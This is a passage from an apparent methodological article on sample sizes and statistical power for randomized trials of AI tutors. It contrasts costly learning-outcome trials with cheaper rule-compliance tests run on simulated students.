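| Final test only, but half the students never use the tutor, so the average effect is 0.05 | 6,270 |
| Final test only, with whole classes of 25 assigned at random | 7,210 |

The last row assumes that 15% of the variation in scores lies between classes. Classmates have the same teacher and are often at a similar level, so 25 students in one class provide much less information than 25 students from different classes. The trial would need about 290 classes in each group.

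Few trials of AI tutors are this large. The one in Sierra Leone assigned 48 classrooms and, judging by the precision of its result, had only about a 13% chance of detecting an effect of 0.1. The Taipei trial had about a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect that size. Its estimate had to be at least 0.13 to be statistically significant, so it could have detected a true effect of 0.1 only by overestimating it. Northcutt and colleagues invited about 70,000 people and ended up with 2,383. With roughly 160 sessions per AI tutor, they could reliably detect a difference between two tutors only if it was about 0.3 standard deviations or more.

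Designers most need trials that compare two versions of a tutor, but these are the most expensive, because the difference in learning between two versions is likely to be smaller than the difference between a tutor and no tutor. Trials are also slow compared with how quickly models change. Google replaced the model behind Gemini six weeks into the trial in Sierra Leone, and Northcutt and colleagues say they did not test retention partly because tutors can become outdated before such a study is published.

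A compliance test is much easier to run. An evaluator needs about 200 independent occasions per version to distinguish a tutor that follows a rule 80% of the time from one that follows it 90% of the time, with the same significance threshold and the same chance of detecting the difference. Simulated students can provide these occasions in an afternoon.

Large platforms are best placed to run the more expensive kind of trial. A company with hundreds of thousands of students can assign them to different versions of the tutor at almost no cost, and its logs already record what the tutor did and how students responded. The hard part is getting enough of those students to take a test several weeks later without the tutor.
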